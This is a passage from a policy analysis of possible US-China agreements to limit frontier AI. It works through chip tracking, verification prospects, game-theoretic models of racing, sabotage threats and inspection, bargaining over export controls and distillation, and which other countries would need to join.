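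The chip rules make the training limits harder to evade. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, and each government has 120 days to find and register such clusters on its territory. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a banned run on a small hidden cluster is impractical, at least until algorithms improve. The rules also require new chips to be tracked from the factory onwards.

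The parties may also cap annual chip production. Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if the stock of compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to respond. A halt that doesn't limit chip production therefore becomes more fragile as it goes on.

To keep advances in algorithms from weakening the limits, the draft bans or controls research into more efficient training, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. It allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as the work does not advance AI's general abilities.

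An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules, but any council member could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore weaken the agreement by refusing to lower a limit that better algorithms had made too generous. The council could also amend the agreement without a vote by the other member states, which might discourage some countries from joining.

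A halt negotiated now would probably need rules on running models that the draft mostly lacks. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem capable enough at AI research for their use to matter much. They warned that once such models existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. A year later, according to Fist and colleagues, the employees' letter described frontier companies as close to fully automating AI research.

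### Which promises other states could check

In a July 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues rated one or two examples from each of their five families of agreement. The table lists them from most to least verifiable.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
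| Share knowledge of AI risks, or supply AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They deliberately assumed four difficult conditions: training is scattered, algorithms improve fast, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail. A method that copes with all four should also work in easier conditions, so an agreement that covered only large civilian data centres might become verifiable sooner than the table suggests.

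The favourable rating for sharing knowledge fits a promise to share some findings better than a promise to share all of them, because it is hard to prove that a government has withheld nothing. Limits on data-centre computation require far more of each state, but they have better long-term prospects because inspectors can visit the hardware.

More demanding promises also require more certainty that they are being kept. Harack and colleagues imagine a verification system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a state's computing hardware, and say that whether the other 20% matters depends on the agreement's purpose. The gap might hardly matter for an exchange of safety information, but it could cause a halt meant to prevent even one dangerous training run to fail.

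### Do heavy limits cost too much, and do light ones achieve anything?

Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the sacrifice. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, but most gave a lower chance. Someone who thinks the risk is 1%, or that five years would be enough to make AI safe, could reasonably reject a halt designed to last for decades.

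Scher and colleagues' point about existing models is stronger in late 2026 than when they made it, because existing models can now do much more. But a halt at today's level would also leave more dangerous models in use than an earlier halt would have.

Another objection is that a halt would give governments new powers to watch researchers and data centres, and that authoritarian leaders could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

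The complaint about light promises is that they do too little. Before the September talks, the United States reportedly suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress called self-policing insufficient after that summer's AI break-outs. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may also prove insufficient, but defends it as a realistic start that could make models in both countries safer even if no binding agreement follows.

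Starting small can make later limits harder to enforce if it delays them. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find and the more capable the models they will have to control. But some light promises would make later limits easier. Scher and colleagues imagine an agreement developing in six stages. In the second, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual lists of their data centres' locations and capacities. The lists would not restrict either country, but a limit on training could not work without them, and each country's intelligence agencies could start checking the other's list as soon as it arrived.

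## When keeping a promise to a rival pays

No court can hold the United States or China to a promise about AI, so an agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, lasting only while each government prefers keeping it to breaking it. Enemies have sometimes kept such agreements. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that potential enemies can cooperate over weapons while remaining enemies, because they share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants and in spending less to prepare for one. An AI agreement needs a similar shared interest, strong enough to outweigh what a government could gain by cheating.

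### Why both sides race when both would rather not

Commentators often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to both companies and countries.

Suppose two states have promised to keep their training runs below a limit, and in each period each state either complies or races. If both comply, each gets a payoff R. If both race, each gets P. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, measured in whatever mix of security and wealth a government cares about. A state that races gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also races. Racing is better whatever the other state does, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by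 complying.

Competitors may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most tasks, even if they know the race is dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms and finds that in a large enough market they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### How a later response can deter cheating

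Governments that deal with each other year after year can respond to cheating. Suppose each side complies until it catches the other cheating, then races in every later period. A cheater gets T for L periods, the time the victim needs to detect the breach and react, and P in every period after that. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight each side puts on the next period compared with the present one, so that a payoff two periods away counts for d².

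Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth [T(1 − dᴸ) + P·dᴸ]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

R ≥ T − dᴸ(T − P),

which rearranges to

dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the response comes after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If it takes four periods, d⁴ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least 0.84. The threat is believable because, once the cheater is racing, racing is also the victim's best reply.

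This is harder to satisfy the longer it takes to respond to cheating. If the response takes four months, a government could value next year at only an eighth of this year and still keep its promise. If it takes four years, the government must value what happens after the next presidential election at least half as much as what happens now. How quickly inspectors could detect cheating depends on what the agreement limits.

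The weight d also falls when a government doubts that the situation will last. If it sees a 20% chance each month that someone will win the race outright, its monthly d cannot exceed 0.8, and a four-month delay is already too long. A fixed end date causes a similar problem. Nobody can punish cheating in the final period, so both sides will cheat then. Expecting that, neither has a reason to comply in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

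*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models a race that ends when AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. While arrival looks unlikely in any one round, restraint can last if both states earn more from developing AI cautiously before it arrives than they would if both accelerated. That condition could easily fail, because faster progress also brings useful products sooner. When AGI looks close, both states have more reason to sprint, and restraint becomes harder to sustain unless they have also come to fear the technology more.

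### When a head start lasts

The calculation so far assumes that the cheater loses its advantage as soon as the other side responds. Suppose instead that the cheater keeps a lasting lead and gets 2.5 rather than 1 in every later period. The right-hand side becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8, and with a four-period delay, d must now be at least 0.95. If the lead is worth 3 or more, no d below 1 is high enough, because the cheater does at least as well after the response as it would have by complying, and it also keeps what it gained before the response.

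| What the cheater gets per period after the response | Lowest d if L = 1 | Lowest d if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as if both had always raced | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2.5, a lasting lead | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | None | None |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, presents a fuller version of this problem for AI. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm can hide its newest model for a set time before releasing it. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a firm that secretly races for eight months gains a lead equal to four months of full-speed work. Its rival can then race too, but does not catch up.

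When the risk of disaster is low, no agreement to keep pace with safety survives in this model, however briefly the firms can hide their work. At intermediate risk, an agreement can survive only if the firms can hide their work for less than a critical length of time. At high risk, fear of disaster holds the firms back even when they can hide their work for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

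In the model, the lead stays the same size after the rival responds. If AI systems did most AI research, the lead could grow, because a state four months ahead would have better automated researchers for those four months, and they would help build still better ones. A cheater might then gain far more than 3 per period, and no threat by its rival to join the race later would deter it.

Nothing like this has happened yet between the United States and China, and the gap between their released models has not steadily widened. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many steps and unevenly across fields. He thinks even a large lead in AI would often take years to become a material advantage, because discoveries still need testing and new weapons still need manufacturing. That would keep the lasting lead small. But a government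 deciding whether to trust a rival has to consider that the employees who signed July's letter on pacing may be right about how soon AI research will be automated.

The two governments also face different temptations. Because the United States has far more compute, it could probably get further during the same delay. An agreement holds only if each side meets the condition with its own numbers.

### The commitment problem

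A lasting lead would also make a state's promises less credible. Suppose Washington told Beijing that it would develop superintelligence first, share the benefits and never use it against China. Washington would have little reason to keep that promise once China could no longer resist. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described this kind of commitment problem as one reason rational states sometimes go to war even when a bargain would leave both better off. A state that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now, because its rival cannot bind itself to be generous later.

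*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this reasoning to argue against Americans who want to race. Those Americans assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and the paper cites an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If superintelligence would bring such an advantage, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it finished, since afterwards their nuclear weapons might no longer deter anyone.

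They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rivals do not understand what is at stake, they cannot see how far the project has got, or they think they might win. In the first case, there is no reason to race. The second is hard to achieve because a project large enough to matter would be hard to hide. The third requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety. If rivals can steal the model, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

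The argument depends on the advantage being both decisive and sudden. If power shifts slowly, neither side reaches a point where it must strike or lose for good, and the two governments can renegotiate as the balance changes.

### When both sides would rather hold back

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a state would want to race even if it were certain its rival would not. The stag hunt drops that assumption. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep to their posts, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers a share of the stag, so he leaves only if he expects the other to leave. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt to explain why states that want peace may still arm against each other.

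Fear of losing control of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In the single-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both proceed at the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If one accelerates alone, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating also imposes a cost c on both countries, for example because nobody can control the resulting system. Accelerating alone pays only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 1.6 before subtracting c, so a government that expects a cost above 1.6 prefers to hold back if the other does.

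The same government would still accelerate if it expected its rival to, because it would suffer the shared harm either way and coming second would add to its loss. In this model, no amount of fear of AI leads one side to hold back alone.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a state prefers mutual restraint once it puts the chance of catastrophe above W/(W + D). W is the value of winning safely and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. The threshold is 50% if the catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, and 10% if it would be nine times as bad. A higher W raises the threshold, and one commenter pointed out that a leader who hoped advanced AI would cure ageing might value winning very highly.

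States may not want an agreement if they think the risk is low enough. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop AI safely earn 59 each. Two who always cut corners each earn 68 multiplied by the chance that they avoid disaster. Both are better off cutting corners until the risk of disaster reaches about 13%.

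Governments' statements are hard to match to one game. Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. This describes a stag hunt, since his reason for racing was that he expected China to race. In January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said much the same about their competitors. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused. But Trump has dismissed the fear that AI might threaten humanity, which suggests that he would want to race even if China stopped. It is also easy for any of them to say they would stop if others did when they do not expect to have to.

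### How much assurance a stag hunt needs

Even if both governments fear AI enough, each has to believe that the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5, racing alone 3, both racing 1, and holding back while the other races 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. But if being left behind means subjugation, worth −10 instead of 0, it needs to be about 85% sure. How bad losing is does not affect the threshold in the LessWrong post, but it greatly affects how much evidence each side will demand. Verification can help both in a prisoner's dilemma, where it has to expose cheating soon enough for punishment to matter, and in a stag hunt, where it mainly has to show each side that the other is keeping its word.

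Faster information can also make rivals less willing to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot resume development once they stop, and that may suspect a rival of being a type that never stops. When news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster. When it travels somewhat faster, each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when news travels faster still. Two governments could reduce this problem by stopping on the same day.

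Unequal rivals may have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. When the two are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough to pause, both race. When the gap is wider, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard still sees a chance to overtake it. Pausing becomes more attractive to both if the loser would share in the benefits, or if neither is sure that superintelligence is possible.

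Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls. These are indirect evidence about governments, because a few leaders would make the decision. A 2023 open letter with 30,000 signatures did not bring about the pause it asked for.

### Threatening to sabotage a cheater

If a lead could become permanent, threatening to race later would not be enough. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher response called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert operations to spoil training runs and, at the extreme, through physical attacks on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

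In the earlier example, sabotage would lower the value of the cheater's lead. Suppose the lead would be worth 3.5 per period, too much for any amount of patience to keep the agreement in force. If the victim has a 40% chance of destroying the project and returning both sides to 1, the lead's expected value falls to 2.5. Compliance can then be worthwhile again if d is at least 0.95. This calculation leaves out the damage from any war that followed, which would deter the cheater further but also make the victim less willing to attempt sabotage.

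Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious threshold for when to attack. A state close to superintelligence might speed up, hoping to finish before it is attacked and then be able to block an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on how little each side could see.

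His point about hundreds of targets is strongest against an attempt to destroy a country's whole AI industry, since spoiling one training run might take only a cyberattack. But a covert attack may look like an ordinary technical fault, and it may not deter a government that does not know it has been punished. The attack would also have to come before the lead became decisive, so it would require earlier and better intelligence than a threat to race would.

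MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that developers would have to guard their models well enough to keep terrorists out, yet leave them open enough for a rival government to watch and sabotage them. It rates the risk of war under such a system as high. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of game models from RAND, the option of a pre-emptive strike also makes the rivalry less stable.

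In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a superpower would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival were about to gain an insurmountable lead. They think governments can still choose whether to add measures that make such threats more stable. Their prediction may be right, but it does not show that the measures would work.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that each make its society more resilient to AI's dangers. He also recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities so that no attack could destroy them. That would make a limit on compute much harder to verify, because inspectors need to be able to find the data centres. Neither side will let them do so if it expects the other to use the locations to plan an attack.

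### Why patience makes bargaining harder

Governments that give more weight to the future find it easier to keep an agreement, but they may take longer to reach one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) treats cooperation as two linked problems: states first bargain over the terms, then enforce them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If they expect a deal to last, its terms matter more, so each state has a stronger reason to hold out for better ones.

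In the earlier example, both states race while they bargain and get 1 instead of 3, so each loses 2 for every period of delay. Suppose a state could wait one period and win terms worth an extra 0.2 per period from then on. If d is 0.5, the better terms are worth only 0.2 today, and the state should sign at once. If d is 0.95, they are worth 3.8, and the state does better to hold out. If both states reason this way, they may keep racing for some time even though the terms they want differ very little.

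## What each side would have to give and get

The United States and China would bargain from unequal positions. The United States leads in AI models and by much more in chips, so the same rule would require each country to give up something different.

### Why equal limits have unequal effects

Suppose the leader's best model is seven months ahead of the follower's, which is about the average American lead. At full speed each country makes one month's worth of progress every month, so the gap stays the same. Three rules that treat both countries alike would each change the gap differently.

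| Rule for both countries | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Stop now | The follower stays seven months' work behind for as long as the halt lasts |
| Develop freely up to a ceiling 12 months' work above the leader's present model | The leader reaches the ceiling after 12 months and the follower after 19, and then they are level |
| Develop at half speed | The follower stays seven months' work behind, but now needs 14 months to do that work |

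A follower would prefer the ceiling, and a leader would prefer the halt or the speed limit. If the ceiling applies only to training compute, better data and algorithms could still leave one country ahead in capability.

Limits on chips raise the same problem. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If the leader has 90 units and the follower has 10, a rule that each must switch off half leaves the ratio at nine to one, while a cap of 10 units each idles 80 of the leader's and none of the follower's. If the cap applied only to AI research and each side spent 5 units on it, the leader would have 85 left for running models and the follower would have 5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack concludes that the American lead is large enough for the United States to slow its research, but a Chinese negotiator could conclude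 from the same figures that China needs limits on how the other 85 units are used.

A leader that stopped alone would eventually lose its lead. In Gan's model, the follower gains a fixed amount *a* each month from its own research and closes a fraction *f* of the remaining gap *G* by copying. With constant speeds, it catches a halted leader after

ln(1 + *fG/a*) / *f* months.

A follower gains less from copying as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. With *f* = 0.132 and *fG/a* = 3.9, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from forecasters' judgments and inferred from them that copying supplies about 80% of the follower's early progress. Nobody has measured that share. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone.

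### When the leader would rather race

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join a treaty, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If a state that expected to win saw no reason to sign, its rival could offer concessions.

Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each country, winning the race is worth 2, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, then racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to the leader and 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.32 to the follower. The leader would reject an equal agreement. But an agreement is worth 2 in total and the race only 1.6, so both would gain from terms worth 1.5 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower.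 If the risk of catastrophe were above 37.5%, the leader would accept equal terms.

Now suppose the leader slows the follower down and raises its own chance of winning to 90%. Racing is then worth 1.44 to the leader and 0.16 to the follower, so the follower will settle for less but the leader will demand more.

Lopsided terms are harder to agree on and harder to keep. Gan assumes that a pause preserves each country's share of control over the technology. In his illustrative example, two countries with equal shares can sustain the pause until month 18.9. If the leader has 55%, they can sustain it only until month 10.8, and if it has 60%, only until month 2.9, because the follower has less to gain by complying.

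### Threatening to throttle China

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, called international collaboration the rational American response to China's progress. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), they added that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a deal that binds both countries. Under the exchange named in their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", China would pace its own development to avoid being throttled. By their own reasoning, it would also need terms that left it a way out of second place.

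Washington already has several ways to slow Chinese developers. Its controls on advanced chips date from October 2022, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how it extended them in 2023 and 2024. According to Rhodium Group, on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' rental of American compute in overseas data centres, added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement and an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would together raise the American compute advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold.

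A threat to impose controls works only alongside a credible promise to lift them. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it gains nothing by slowing down. The November rule was already final when it came out three days before the Shenzhen summit, so it could not serve as a threat.

### Extending the lead first

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States should widen its lead over China. The company thinks prompt action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese developers from using foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, punish the copying of American models and promote exports of American AI.

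Anthropic argues that developers need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to train models, so a lead in chips becomes a lead in research. It expects this effect to strengthen as AI does more of the research. It says a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks a long American lead would ease that pressure and give the United States leverage to win Chinese cooperation on AI governance. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

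The paper does not say what China would get for cooperating. In its preferred scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, which is close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse. A bigger lead would also reduce Washington's need for a deal, as in the example above, and could provoke the early attack that Katzke and Futerman warn of. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

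A lead is useful even if China never agrees to anything. According to Bauschard, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only as much as they are ahead. On that view, every extra month of lead is a month that American developers could spend on safety.

### Refusing to bargain

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any deal. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they say that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but avoids the obligations, and they expect the same with AI. American law would make American companies comply, they argue, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They add that China, because it is behind, would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. They compare such conduct with Germany's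 violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control.

They also think AI is poorly suited to arms control because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could count. They would instead deny chips, cloud access, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and develop American AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years.

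Their claim that China would gain from a treaty fits a common ceiling much better than a halt, which would keep China behind if both sides obeyed it. This may explain why they say Beijing wants AI arms control while Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse a deal, since Beijing could want a ceiling and still reject a halt.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody could enforce a treaty, citing servers allegedly diverted through Singapore and Chinese customers who kept using OpenAI's models after the company barred them. But their own policy requires Washington to track the same chips and customers without any Chinese help. Their distrust of Beijing is a reason to demand terms under which neither side gains by cheating, as any self-enforcing agreement must have. The Center for American Progress likewise says that a pacing deal would need mutual self-interest but not mutual trust.

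### How Chinese officials and scholars see chip controls

Mark Beall writes in Townhall (2026) that many Chinese officials he met understood the shared danger from AI but complained about export controls. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Fudan University, 2026), by three researchers, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". It is easier to check whether a shipment has arrived than to judge a promise to be responsible.

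Sales of Nvidia's H200 show why Beijing may refuse even a concession. In January 2026 Washington moved these chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case approval, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). By May it had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan researchers wrote. The American rules required that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Trump said China wanted to develop its own chips, but the Fudan researchers say he overlooked the American conditions, and that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

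Chinese analysts also say that the controls will speed up the switch to domestic chips, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Tao concedes, however, that tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile in order to influence Washington, and notes that Chinese AI executives name the chip shortage as a main constraint.

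Both effects could be real if the shortage hurts now and domestic production eases it later. In that case, an offer to lift the controls would lose value each year. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the American compute advantage in 2030 is seventeenfold, but it falls to fivefold if Chinese chip production grows fast.

### What the two sides could exchange

Chips are an awkward thing to trade for restraint in AI, because each shipment would add to China's capacity for breakout and Washington could not take the chips back if China broke the agreement. Rented compute would be easier to withdraw, since the provider could cut off a customer at once, but Beijing might not want to depend on it for the same reason. In another of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers, and the US advantage falls from sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold or threefold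 in 2030.

American critics also object to selling access. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the Trump administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder" without a coherent strategy. Under an AI agreement, Washington would at least ask for restraint rather than revenue in return for access.

Trade concessions would not add directly to either country's AI capacity. In September the two governments announced the incident channel alongside a pledge to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither is known to have been offered in exchange for the other. Tariff threats are less effective than they were because China has reduced its dependence on the American market, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* explains. China has also shown that it will withhold critical minerals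 and magnets, so it could offer secure supplies of both in exchange for looser chip controls.

The two countries could also share AI's benefits. Benefits that arrived month by month while both sides complied, such as access to American models for medicine or cyberdefence, would be worth more to China than a promise to share after the race was won.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal. A White House memorandum issued before the May summit alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China.

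A ban on large training runs would not keep the two countries' relative positions fixed if Chinese developers could go on improving smaller models with answers from American ones, so Washington would probably insist on a clause against it. Beijing could promise to punish companies that use false accounts, and American developers could offer Chinese companies licensed access for agreed purposes. The American developers could detect suspicious accounts but might struggle to prove who was behind them.

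Ending distillation would probably not widen the gap much. In Gan's model, halving the rate of all copying, not just distillation, extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5.

Copying also means that the US would lose less of its lead by slowing down alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack adds that American laboratories could use the time gained to improve their security, and that without better security China could take much of their lead overnight.

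### Which other countries would have to join

An agreement between only two states would leave out most of the firms that make advanced chips. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would have to help keep chips and chipmaking machines from countries outside the agreement. Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwanese factories might have to take part under a separate arrangement.

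Countries that host data centres matter too. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia. Inspectors who could visit only American and Chinese territory would miss those training runs.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries, and what would happen if an outsider bought enough chips to match the largest training run the agreement allows. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could resume development before the outsider caught up.

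More members would close more gaps but slow down decisions. Scher and colleagues would keep the number of parties small so that the agreement could adapt quickly, and would add states to its governing council if they had significant power or particular leverage over AI development.

### What open-weight models do to a two-party deal

Open-weight models give any outsider with enough chips a head start, and the best Chinese one was only about three months behind the American frontier in Raschka's comparison. If two governments halted their own development but allowed such releases, they would help everyone else catch up.

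If open release were banned, Beijing would lose some influence abroad and its companies would lose the freedom to publish their models. The Fudan researchers say that free Chinese models attract foreign developers, who may then adopt Chinese tools and cloud services. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open release, but Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Washington would also have to change its policy, since its 2025 AI Action Plan supports open-weight models.

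## How inspection conflicts with secrecy

Whatever terms the United States and China agreed on, each would want to check that the other was keeping them. The more an inspector sees, the harder it is to cheat, but the inspector may also learn things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips also sees how the building is guarded and cooled, and perhaps whom it serves.

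### When inspection makes a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the conflict between inspection and secrecy has prevented more agreements than the fear of cheating has. They ask why governments refuse to let rivals inspect wherever they like, since doing so could end that fear.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. If the first arms, the second may attack or arm in response, at a cost to both. A deal avoids those costs, and the watching state can use the savings to reward restraint. In each period a secret programme has a chance *p* of succeeding, and if it does not succeed, the watching state has a chance *q* of noticing it. The deal deters secret arming if

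*d*[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *dpG* − *k*.

*S* is the two sides' combined saving from the deal, *G* is the cheater's gain if the programme succeeds, *k* is the cost of trying, and *d* is again the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because its rival notices the programme or because the finished weapon reveals the cheating.

Suppose *d* is 0.95, *S* is 2, *G* is 9 and *k* is 0.1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success per period, the watching state needs at least a 33% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20%, the watching state needs at least 81%.

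There is also an upper limit on how much inspectors can see. The deal must be worth at least as much to the inspecting state as attacking with the help of what it has learned, and at least as much to the inspected state as expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If those two alternatives add up to more than the deal is worth, no terms can satisfy both sides. In the example, the whole dispute is worth 20. Suppose each state would get 9 from a conflict without inspections. A deal is then possible only if inspections raise the inspecting state's payoff from conflict to no more than 10.2 when the programme has a 10% chance of success, or 9.3 when it has a 20% chance. A faster programme therefore requires closer inspection but also makes it less acceptable.

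The model predicts a deal without inspectors when a state can see enough with its own satellites and spies, and no deal when the necessary inspections would reveal too much. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however powerful the weapon, because with perfect monitoring a cheater gets no more of a head start than it would have had without a deal. The earlier calculation for a lasting lead was less favorable to a deal because it assumed that cheating would go undetected for at least one period.

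A state that is ahead in AI may also object to monitoring because it would give rivals early warning. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, points out that if a large enough lead brings a decisive advantage, such warning would weaken it, so the leader would have no incentive to take part.

### Iraq and the years between the world wars

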